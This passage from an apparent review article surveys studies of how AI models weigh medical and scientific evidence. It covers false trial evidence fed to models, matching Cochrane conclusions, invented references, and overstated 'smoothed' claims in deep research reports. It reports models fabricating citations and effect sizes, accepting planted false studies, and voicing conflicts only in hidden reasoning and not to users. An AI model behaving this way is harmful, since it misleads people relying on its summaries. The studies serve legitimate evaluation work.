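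Some models explained the problem away. For example, one model wrote that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Telling models to be sceptical helped a little, but no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

Mo and colleagues also examined the internal activity of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it read altered trials with a toaster in place of the treatment. They trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether a word referred to a treatment or an everyday object. After about six mentions of "toaster", the classifier identified it as a treatment. Scattering the word through unrelated sentences from medical trials did not have this effect, so consistently describing toasters as a treatment seems to have overridden what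 the model had learned about them.

Two remedies each made small models more likely to notice the problem, but the models usually still followed the evidence. In one, another model flagged implausible evidence, and in the other, the model answered from its own knowledge before reading the trials.

Accepting "blirbex" is not a mistake, because new drugs have unfamiliar names. Even for the bowling ball, the question was usually what the supplied studies showed, and a model could answer that accurately while warning that the studies made no sense. Mo and colleagues are concerned that the models answered confidently and without warnings, but they don't claim that models should always reject strange evidence. A blanket rule against poisons is not a good solution either, since doctors use arsenic trioxide to treat a form of leukaemia.

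### When prior knowledge should count

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) gives the standard rule from probability theory for how much evidence it should take to overturn an expectation. The odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

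Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of a significant result if a treatment works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A significant result then has a likelihood ratio of 16.

- For a drug similar to others that work, the odds beforehand might be 1 to 2. After the trial they are 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.
- For a remedy with no plausible way of working, they might be 1 to 999. After the trial they are 16 to 999, a probability of under 2%.
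- If three independent trials of that remedy all gave significant results, the odds would be about 4 to 1, or 80%.

A model would therefore be right to accept the first result and doubt the second, even if the two trials were equally good. But it should change its answer as independent evidence builds up. Similar reasoning applies to how far it should discount a low-quality trial, because a poor design makes a positive result more likely even when the treatment does nothing.

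Models are not yet good at this calculation. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models real experimental results and asked how likely a related biological hypothesis was to be true, for instance that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked true hypotheses above false ones about 74–75% of the time, but the probabilities they gave were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time.

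When Igoe and colleagues added results one at a time, the models generally revised their judgments in the right direction but by too much. After the researchers trained an open model on tasks of this kind, its revisions were close to the size the results justified. The test used short structured summaries with equal numbers of true and false hypotheses, so it may not show how models weigh full papers.

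Prior knowledge helps less against fraud because many fabricated studies report results that look ordinary. Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, checked 200,000 systematic reviews for retracted articles from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research. About 300 of the reviews (0.15%) included such articles in their evidence. The true number is probably higher because the study could count only articles that journals had already retracted. Several papers from one mill could also look like independent confirmation, and the calculation above would then greatly overstate the evidence.

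In these cases, a model needs information about the paper itself, such as whether the journal has retracted it. A model that can search won't necessarily find this information. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles in mid-2025. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight of the articles. Three tools designed for research, Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, did not complete all five correctly for any article. When asked for an overview of a topic, each tool included the retracted article without a warning in two to eight of the 15 cases.

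### Telling the reader about the conflict

A document that contradicts what a model has learned may be right or wrong, so the model should at least mention the conflict. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) checked how often five models do so. They chose 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then generated documents arguing for a wrong answer.

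In multiple-choice tests using these documents and two older collections, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often. Gemini and two open models mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning, which chat services often hide, than in their explanations to the user. Models that mentioned the conflict were more likely to keep the right answer.

In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from a supplied document, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The models had rated the plausibility, so experts might have ranked the documents differently. But the pattern suggests that models are less likely to warn users about errors that are harder for users to spot.

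Luo and colleagues gave no special instructions about reporting conflicts, so asking models to report them might help. In MedMisBench, however, warning three models in the prompt that the added information might be false reduced the share of correct answers they abandoned by only 10 to 14 percentage points. On one difficult set of questions, letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web and check its sources reduced that share much more, from 81.5% to 16.1%.

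## When studies disagree, do models reach the conclusions of expert reviewers?

Reviewers have to draw one answer from all the trials they gather on a question, even if the trials disagree. Cochrane's reviewers have done this for thousands of medical questions, and they publish their answers and the studies behind them, so researchers can give a model the same studies and check whether it reaches the same conclusion.

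### Pooling and counting votes

The simplest way to settle a disagreement is to count votes. A reader sorts the studies into those that found a benefit, those that found harm and those that found no significant difference, then sides with the largest group. This ignores how precise each study is and treats every inconclusive result as a vote for "no effect".

Suppose three trials test whether a treatment helps people survive, and each finds a log risk ratio of 0.19 with a standard error of 0.16. The risk ratio is 1.21, so survival was 21% more common with the treatment.

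1. For a single trial, the 95% confidence interval is 0.19 ± 1.96 × 0.16, or −0.12 to 0.50. As a risk ratio, that is 0.88 to 1.65, which includes 1, so each trial is inconclusive.
2. To pool the trials, a reviewer weights each one by 1 divided by its squared standard error, here 39.1. The weights are equal, so the pooled log risk ratio is still 0.19.
3. The pooled standard error is 1/√(3 × 39.1), or 0.092.
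4. The pooled interval is 0.19 ± 1.96 × 0.092, or 0.01 to 0.37. The pooled risk ratio is therefore 1.21 (1.01 to 1.45).

All three votes are for "no difference", but the pooled result favours the treatment. Adding more trials of this size makes voting worse. If the true effect is 0.19, each trial has only about a 22% chance of a significant result. Among 30 such trials, six or seven would probably be significant, so the vote would go heavily against the treatment, even though the pooled estimate would be about 6.5 standard errors from no effect.

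Weighting matters more when the trials differ in size. If a small fourth trial found a risk ratio of 0.67 with a standard error of 0.40, it would have a quarter of the votes but only 5% of the weight. The pooled risk ratio would become 1.17 (0.98 to 1.40) and would no longer be significant, so even a small trial can change whether a borderline result is significant.

Reviewers also assess each trial for bias and grade the certainty of the evidence, usually with the GRADE scheme. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high". Reviewers lower it to "moderate", "low" or "very low" if the trials have serious flaws, disagree for no clear reason, address a slightly different question from the review's or give imprecise results, or if unfavourable trials seem to be missing. They may therefore calculate a pooled effect and still conclude that they don't know whether the treatment works. If the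 trials differ too much, reviewers may not pool them.

### Giving models the same studies

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedEvidence, 284 questions drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome under one treatment compares with the outcome under another. The model receives the studies that the reviewers relied on and chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't reach a conclusion, and "insufficient data" means that there was too little to analyse.

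Three annotators wrote the questions and checked that they were answerable. They kept a question only if studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis reported usable numbers. Models therefore have to weigh the evidence but not search for it.

Polzak and colleagues tested 25 models from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of questions (95% confidence interval 56% to 68%), and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Without the studies, DeepSeek V3 scored 32.4%, so it was using them. Extra medical training did not improve the models and often made them worse. Models built to reason at length did no better overall than the others, and size made little difference beyond about 70 billion parameters.

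One question, which closely resembles the pooling example, asks whether more people survive to leave hospital if an untrained bystander gives continuous chest compressions than if the bystander pauses for rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference. The reviewers pooled them and found better survival with continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, 1.01 to 1.46). A model given the same trials answered "no difference" because survival rates were similar in all three.

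The researchers also asked three doctors to answer 20 questions each, using the same material as the models. The doctors spent about ten minutes on each question and averaged 72%. The best of them scored 75%, higher than any model. But they answered only 60 questions in total and got 43 right, so their true rate could plausibly be from about 59% to 82%, and the comparison doesn't establish that doctors do better than DeepSeek V3. The doctors differed from the reviewers on more than a quarter of the questions, which suggests that some of the models' errors reflect the difficulty of the task.

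### When the studies point away from the review

Polzak and colleagues then sorted the questions by how many of the individual studies supported the review's answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all of them did and 41% of the time when none did. The questions with no supporting studies should include some like the one about chest compressions, where the answer appears only when the studies are pooled, and others where the reviewers distrusted what the studies reported.

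The sorting method probably exaggerates the gap, because DeepSeek V3 also did the sorting. The researchers gave it one study at a time and counted the study as agreeing with the review if the model's answer matched the review's. When a question has only one study, this is almost the same task as the test, so questions that DeepSeek V3 gets wrong tend to land in the "none agree" group. Two doctors who checked a sample of these labels agreed with them 74% of the time. Other models also did better when more of the studies agreed with the review, which supports the finding, although they may have misread the same studies as DeepSeek V3.

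The 41% is also evidence that DeepSeek V3 was not simply counting votes. If no single study led it to the review's answer, a vote among the studies could not have produced that answer, yet the model reached it in about two cases out of five. It may have combined the results informally, or its answers may have changed with the wording of the prompt. In the worked examples that the researchers examined in detail, DeepSeek V3 described the studies one after another and did not try to pool their results formally. The basic prompt did not include instructions to do so, so a model given statistical software and instructions to use it might do better.

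### Recognising weak evidence

All 25 models did poorly when the right answer was "uncertain effect", and they often chose "no difference" instead. "No difference" fits a risk ratio of 1.00 with an interval from 0.95 to 1.05, which is good evidence that two treatments perform about equally. If the interval runs from 0.40 to 2.50, the effect is uncertain, because either treatment could be more than twice as risky as the other.

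For example, one question compares daily testing with ten days of isolation for people exposed to Covid-19 at school. The trial found a ratio of 0.96 for infections with symptoms (interval 0.75 to 1.22). The reviewers called the effect on all infections uncertain because the interval was wide and test data for staff were missing from about a fifth of the schools. DeepSeek V3 had the full paper but answered "no difference" without mentioning either problem. It also relied on the figure for infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections. No other model got this question right either.

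In another case, two trials of people with HIV and cryptococcal infection compared early with delayed HIV treatment. One found significantly more cases of an inflammatory reaction with early treatment, and the other found no significant difference. A model answered "higher", matching the first trial. The reviewers answered "uncertain effect" because there were few cases, and because diagnosing the reaction is rather subjective and the staff doing it knew which treatment each patient had received.

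DeepSeek V3 sometimes detected such problems. In a trial of 87 premature babies, two in one group and none in the other developed a serious bowel disease. DeepSeek V3 answered that the numbers were too small to draw a conclusion, and it was the only model to match the reviewers.

Prompts that describe how experts work have helped little. Polzak and colleagues told the models to act as Cochrane authors, summarise each study's design and patients, and grade its evidence. The weakest models improved, but several of the strongest got worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. With this prompt, the models still did worse on questions with weaker evidence.

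Mo and colleagues used 203 of the same questions in their study of implausible treatments. Telling a model that it was an experienced clinician and Cochrane author made no difference on these questions. Telling it to be sceptical made it answer "uncertain" more often and agree with the reviews less. However, they had removed every question to which the reviewers' answer was "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data", so answering "uncertain" more often could only lower the score. Their results don't show whether a sceptical prompt would help when the evidence is weak.

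In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) asked GPT-5 to answer questions from about 8,500 Cochrane reviews and rate the quality of the evidence, without giving it any studies. It gave the right answer (yes, no or not enough evidence) 67.8% of the time, but chose the right one of five quality levels only 38.8% of the time. Its F1 score was 0.80 on questions whose answer was "yes" and 0.33 on those whose answer was "not enough evidence".

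The 67.8% score is only about seven points better than always answering "yes", which was correct for about 61% of the questions. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 60.3%, no better than always answering "yes". GPT-4o had written the questions and the answer key from the reviews' abstracts, and when Wang and Chen checked 100 of the question-answer pairs by hand, 86 were fully consistent with the abstract. The low score on evidence quality mostly reflects GPT-5's recall of the reviews, and the model might grade the evidence better if given the studies.

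In a related test, GPT-4o-mini rated the evidence behind heart-disease guidelines on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings were roughly in the right order but close together. Recommendations backed by several randomised trials or meta-analyses averaged 4.1 to 4.2, while those based on limited data or expert opinion averaged 3.6 to 3.8. Someone who saw only a rating of 3.7 would reasonably think the evidence was fairly good.

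### Writing the conclusion

In MedEvidence, models choose among five answers, but a reviewer also has to write the conclusion. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested this with 81 meta-analyses published between 2018 and 2025, which drew on 2,250 studies in total. The models wrote each meta-analysis's main conclusion, and a panel of three models compared it with the published one. The panel scored it from 0 (contradictory) to 5 (equivalent), where 3 means that the main finding is there but details are missing. One of the judges, o4-mini, was also among the models tested.

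The table shows the average scores for three of the models.

| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The title only | 2.10 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| The title, with prompts to work in steps | 2.90 | 2.70 | 1.77 |
| Search results from 25,000 abstracts | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.31 |
| The abstracts of all the right studies | 3.16 | 2.79 | 2.58 |
| The same abstracts with their findings reversed | 1.01 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

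Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score in the study, 3.17, when given all the right abstracts. It scored 2.90 when given none of the research, so the abstracts added only about a quarter of a point. It may have memorized some of the published meta-analyses or guessed their findings from the titles. The abstracts helped Gemma much more, raising its score by about 0.8.

The selection of meta-analyses may also have favoured Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ha and colleagues had the model judge whether each published conclusion could be inferred from the abstracts, then dropped the papers it rated poorly. That cut the pool from 1,463 papers to 187, from which they drew the final 81. Conclusions that depend on judging conflicting or flawed trials are harder to infer from abstracts, so the filter probably removed many of the cases that would best test how a model handles disagreement.

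The instructions also discouraged caution. They asked for the "central, affirmative findings" and told the model not to comment on whether the evidence was complete, although they allowed essential caveats. They also told the model to use only the abstracts and no outside knowledge. A model that followed these instructions would have reported the false findings in the reversed abstracts, so the scores of about 1 on those abstracts are unsurprising.

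To check the judging models' scores, nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or health science scored conclusions from 20 of the meta-analyses. Their average scores were close to the judging models' averages, but the human and model scores for a single conclusion could differ by 1.5 points or more. The averages in the table are therefore more reliable than the score of any one conclusion.

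### Newer models and searching the web

MedEvidence and MedMeta include no models newer than 2025. The closest evidence for 2026 models comes from a harder test in which agents also have to find the studies. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) used 268 Cochrane reviews published after January 2025, too recent for any model in its main test to have seen in training. The agents could search the web, but software blocked the review itself and pages likely to reveal its findings.

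One model split each agent's conclusion into single facts, and another compared them with the review. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by the share that it doesn't contradict. Recall is the share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the agent covers. Suppose an agent states 20 facts, of which the review supports ten and contradicts two. Its precision is 0.50 × 0.90, or 0.45. If it also covers four of the reviewers' ten facts, its recall is 0.40, and its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.42.

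That is slightly better than any agent's average score. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the highest F1 in the main test, at 0.337, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 in a later round. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers. These F1 scores can't be compared directly with the MedEvidence percentages, partly because an agent loses precision when it makes a true statement that the review doesn't contain.

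The agents had more trouble interpreting studies than finding them. Jung and colleagues read 20 of the agents' logs and found errors in interpreting the evidence in 18 and errors in finding or choosing sources in six. Some agents treated evidence as firm when the reviewers had called it very uncertain, and some gave effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

Depending on the system, between 44.8% and 84.0% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that a judging model labelled as contradicting the review. These figures may overstate the problem, because a conclusion can contain dozens of facts and a single wrong label is enough for it to be counted. If the judging model mislabelled 3% of sound facts as contradictions, about half of all flawless conclusions with 24 facts would appear to contain one. Some labelling errors are likely, since two doctors who labelled a sample of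 facts agreed on only 69% of them. Still, the researchers found that models often reversed the direction of a treatment's effect, which is a serious mistake.

Access to the finished review helped less than one might expect. Jung and colleagues put the same questions to OpenEvidence, a service for doctors, without blocking any sources. Its F1 was 0.522, and 50.8% of its conclusions contained at least one contradiction. The project's public dashboard, SciConBench (2026), now tests the latest model from each of seven laboratories every month with the reviews blocked, and reports that a high proportion of conclusions still contradict the review at least once.

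### How good is the answer key?

All these tests treat published conclusions as correct (Cochrane's, except in MedMeta), so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

In MedEvidence, the annotators recorded "no difference" whenever the reviewers had written that there was no *significant* difference. This builds the mistake of treating a non-significant difference as no difference into the answer key. If a pooled result was inconclusive, a careful model might answer "uncertain effect" and be marked wrong. The answer key gives "no difference" for about a third of the questions, though in some of those the evidence does show that the treatments perform about equally.

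The reviewers also had more information than the models. MedEvidence supplied the full text of only 114 of its 329 studies and the abstracts of the other 215. With only an abstract, a model may have had no way to detect a flaw that made the reviewers uncertain. But missing text doesn't explain most of the errors. When the researchers compared full papers with abstracts on the same questions, the best models usually did better with the full papers, but DeepSeek R1, for example, gained only about five percentage points. Many weaker models did worse with the full papers, probably because the papers were so long.

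Expert reviewers disagree with each other even when they have all the information. According to *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, human reviewers agree on a trial's overall risk of bias about 80% of the time at best, and sometimes much less. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared one set of model judgements with those of two groups of reviewers. When judging the overall risk of bias for the effect of being assigned to a treatment, the model matched Cochrane's reviewers 57.5% of the time and a separate group 65% of the time. For the effect of keeping to the treatment, it matched both groups 70% of the time. A model's score can therefore change by several points depending on which experts it is compared with.

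Cochrane's conclusions can also change when new trials appear. *DeepEvidence* (2026) built a test from reviews whose conclusions had changed between versions, and asked models to identify the studies added in the newer version. According to earlier research cited by Jung and colleagues, most updates to Cochrane reviews leave the conclusions unchanged. Borderline results are the most likely to change, such as the one on chest compressions, whose interval begins at 1.01.

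## Why do AI research summaries sound more certain than their sources?

A summary can get the direction of a finding right and still state it too strongly. This matters most with deep research systems, language models that search many sources and then write long cited reports, because people increasingly read these reports instead of the studies.

Suppose a report states that "drug A prevents strokes in adults" and cites a trial by Smith. At least five things could be wrong:

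1. Smith's trial doesn't exist.
2. The trial exists, but it measured blood pressure, not strokes.
3. It found fewer strokes, but only in people over 75.
4. Two larger trials found no benefit, and the report leaves them out.
5. The report cites all three trials but presents them as if they agreed.

A reader could catch the first error in a minute by searching a database. The second and third take longer because the reader has to open the paper. A reader who opens the paper can still miss the last two, because Smith's trial may really have found a benefit and the problem is visible only in the other trials.

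### Invented references

Early chatbots were known for making up references. Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) gave three of them the inclusion criteria of 11 systematic reviews about a shoulder injury and asked for matching studies. They counted a reference as invented if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. By that measure, GPT-4 invented 28.6% of its references, GPT-3.5 invented 39.6%, and Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, invented 91.4%.

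Newer models still cite papers that appear not to exist when they can't search the web. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. Among the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four databases.

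That is higher than GPT-4's rate in 2024, but the newer test was probably harder. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was itself a fake that had been published, so there may have been no obvious real paper to recall.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were invented. Across all 26 models, only about half of the references with a real title and a working identifier listed the right authors. In the others, the first author was typically correct and the model had made up the rest.

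Searching the web reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten search-connected systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Some of these may have been real pages that the archive never copied.

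The two deep research systems together invented 10.7% of the addresses they supplied, compared with 4.8% for eight simpler systems. But Google's system supplied nearly three quarters of the deep research group's addresses and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. The gap between the groups therefore reflects Google's system more than deep research in general.

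### Real references that don't support the sentence

A working link is weak evidence that the sentence citing it is right. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 14 models researched questions and wrote cited reports, and another model compared each sentence with the page it cited. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic. But how often the pages supported the facts in the sentence ranged from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

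When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models were overloaded and mixed up facts from different pages.

The scoring may also have contributed. If a paragraph had a single citation at the end, the researchers applied it to every uncited sentence before it. A model that wrote longer passages between citations after a longer search would have scored worse even if it had read its sources just as carefully. The judging model also counted uncertain cases as failures, so the true level of support may be somewhat higher.

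### Findings stretched beyond the people studied

A model can cite the right paper and still apply its result to more people than the study supports. The main evidence comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared the conclusions of 4,900 summaries with those of the original abstracts and articles. The summaries came from ten models, four tested from early 2024 and six in March 2025.

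The researchers called a conclusion "generalised" if it described a whole category without saying how many or which members ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. In one trial, either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as an "effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, which leaves out the doses and the 26 weeks and adds a broad claim of safety.

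Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries did. A dash marks a combination that Peters and Chin-Yee did not test.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
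| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The study's best-known figure, that three models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, is the difference in percentage points between the models' rates of overgeneralisation and the abstracts' own rate of 20%. The low end is DeepSeek with a plain request (46 minus 20), and the high end is LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt (93 minus 20).

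Asking for accuracy made summaries less accurate for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies made the models more likely to produce them, much as people told not to think of an elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this.

They also report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This repeats the mistake of treating a significant result and a non-significant one as if they differed from each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40% of summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 in 41%, but only ChatGPT-4.5's difference from the abstracts was significant. Claude 2 generalised about as often as the abstracts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so twice as often.

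Experts generalised less often than the models they were compared with. Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 full articles that specialists had summarised for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*, and had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise them too. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The share of summaries with such a conclusion rose by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% of the experts' summaries had generalised, the odds would be 0.25, and multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21, or 55% of summaries.

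The measure depends on grammar, so it counts mild changes along with serious ones. It counts changing "was associated with" to "is associated with", which few readers would notice. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. No one seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models. Doing so would be worthwhile because the rates varied so much between versions.

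### How the smoothing study works

The last two errors on the list involve several studies at once, so checking one sentence against one source can miss them. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett introduced a way to measure them together in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (October 2026). They call a claim smoothed if it draws on several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants.

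Their method can be followed with the claim that drug A prevents strokes.

1. GPT-5-mini extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keeps any hedges and conditions. If the report said "may prevent strokes", the word "may" has to stay.
2. It reads the full text of every document the report cites and collects quotations that support the claim.
3. It reads them all again as a sceptic, looking for quotations that contradict or limit the claim.
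4. It groups the quotations by aspect. Findings about age might go in one group and findings about dose in another, whichever document they came from.
5. GPT-5 weighs the evidence in each group and scores the claim from 1 to 5.

The grouping is meant to avoid vote counting. Ten quotations in favour and three against reveal little if the ten are all about patients over 75 and the three are about everyone else.

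The score measures how much a claim would have to change to be faithful to the evidence. A claim scored 1 needs no change, and one scored 2 needs an added caveat. A claim scored 3 leaves out an important condition, so the claim itself has to be reworded. A claim scored 4 leaves out or understates substantial contrary evidence, and a faithful version would be much narrower or would present the evidence as mixed. A claim scored 5 needs a different conclusion.

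### Seven systems and four sets of questions

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets, mostly about computing and AI. DR Tulu and QUEST are open research systems, and the GPT and Claude models used ordinary web search. The ranges below show each system's lowest and highest results across the four datasets.

| System | Average score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
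|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 2.49–2.70 | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 22–35% |

The two best systems left out an important condition in about a quarter of their main conclusions. Gemini did so in nearly all of its main conclusions, and 22–35% of its claims were severely smoothed (a score of at least 4).

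The last column also roughly measures how often reports leave out contrary evidence. This measure is incomplete because the sceptical pass covers only documents the report cites. If a system never cites the two larger trials of drug A, they can't affect its score.

Gemini cited 31 to 49 documents per report on average, compared with 9 to 20 for Luna and Sol. This gave the sceptical pass more places to find objections, which could have inflated Gemini's scores. But when Singha Roy and colleagues compared reports from the same system, those with more documents were no more smoothed than the others, so the number of documents probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

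### Do people agree with the scores?

To check the scoring, two of the researchers scored 73 claims themselves without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the first researcher almost as often, giving the same score 56% of the time and coming within one point 93% of the time.

The agreement is weaker for high scores, which matter most. The first researcher gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored that high. If that share holds more widely, nearly four in ten of the claims in the table's third column would not count as materially smoothed by a human reader's standard.

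GPT-5 also exaggerated the differences between systems. The researcher's average scores were 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, a gap of 0.75, while GPT-5's average scores on the same claims were 1.33 apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the two systems even further apart, by about 1.5 points. This suggests that GPT-5's wider gap wasn't caused by it favouring Luna, which also comes from OpenAI.

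All the judges ranked Luna best and Gemini worst, with DR Tulu between them. They disagreed about how high the scores should be, and Luna's average ranged from 1.71 to 2.88 depending on the judge, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

### What smoothed claims look like

Singha Roy and colleagues noticed three recurring patterns. In one, a report combines findings that no study has tested together. For example, separate studies had shown that three techniques can each reduce the cost of running a large model in some settings. A report concluded that using all three "ensures" that very large models stay fast, although none of its sources had tested the combination and each technique adds some overhead.

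Some reports also drop the conditions of a result. Luna wrote that one method of training models to reason appeared stronger than another across a broad range of tests, and this claim scored 4. When Luna had the full papers, it added that the two studies had run the tests differently and that the comparison didn't establish which method was better. That version scored 1. Peters and Chin-Yee measured a similar problem, so it persists in newer models.

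The third pattern is to declare a question settled. One report described a way for hospitals to train a shared model without exchanging patient records. It claimed that this "fundamentally resolves" the difficulty that hospitals have different kinds of patients, while "strictly preserving" privacy, a claim that scored 5. According to the cited papers, the method reduces this difficulty and the privacy risks but doesn't eliminate either.

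The wording of a question can make a summary sound more certain than its sources. If a user asks which of two approaches is more promising, the system has to pick one or challenge the question, and it often picks one and drops the qualifications. When asked for an overview, it may generalize one finding to the whole topic.

### Reading snippets

One possible cause is that the systems open few of the pages they cite. On the largest dataset, Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none. It worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or about 90 words. A snippet might contain a trial's main result but is unlikely to include the trial's limitations.

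Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited. It may have read more, since Anthropic's search tool passes page content to the model in encrypted form and the researchers couldn't tell how much was included. QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited but smoothed more than Luna, so opening pages is not enough. However, QUEST saw only extracts that another model chose to fit what QUEST was looking for, and these could easily leave out the objections.

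Comparisons between systems can't isolate the effect of reading, because the systems differ in many other ways. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents that each had cited, turned off web search and had them write the reports again. In some versions of the experiment, they also told the models to state the conditions of each result, point out disagreements, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion and avoid conclusive language unless the sources justified it.

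| Version | Luna: claims scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: claims scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Giving the models full text instead of snippets reduced smoothing a little, as did instructing them to report conditions and disagreements. Doing both cut it by more than half, probably because the snippets left out the conditions and disagreements, and a model with the full text but no instructions was not prompted to mention them. Reading snippets is therefore one cause of smoothing, but about an eighth of Luna's claims and a quarter of Sonnet 5's were still smoothed with the full text.

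These instructions worked better than the accuracy prompt in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, perhaps because they specified what to do. They could also make a model too cautious, and the smoothing score wouldn't show this, because a claim that understates the evidence can still score 1. *CalBrief* (2026), a small test with 16 sets of AI papers, found that an explicit policy for matching claims to evidence made models systematically too conservative. In Singha Roy and colleagues' examples, however, the main conclusions usually remained, with conditions added.

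### Overstated abstracts

Sometimes the source itself is overstated. Researchers have tested this directly, using abstracts that put a favourable spin on their results. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that about 60% of abstracts contain spin when the trial's main result was not significant.

One study tested 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 30 abstracts of cancer trials with spin and 30 rewritten versions without it. Cancer researchers and doctors had rated the same abstracts in an earlier study, and spin raised their rating of the treatment's benefit by 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It raised the ratings of all 22 models by more than that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin with 97% accuracy when asked to look for it, so recognising spin wasn't its main difficulty.

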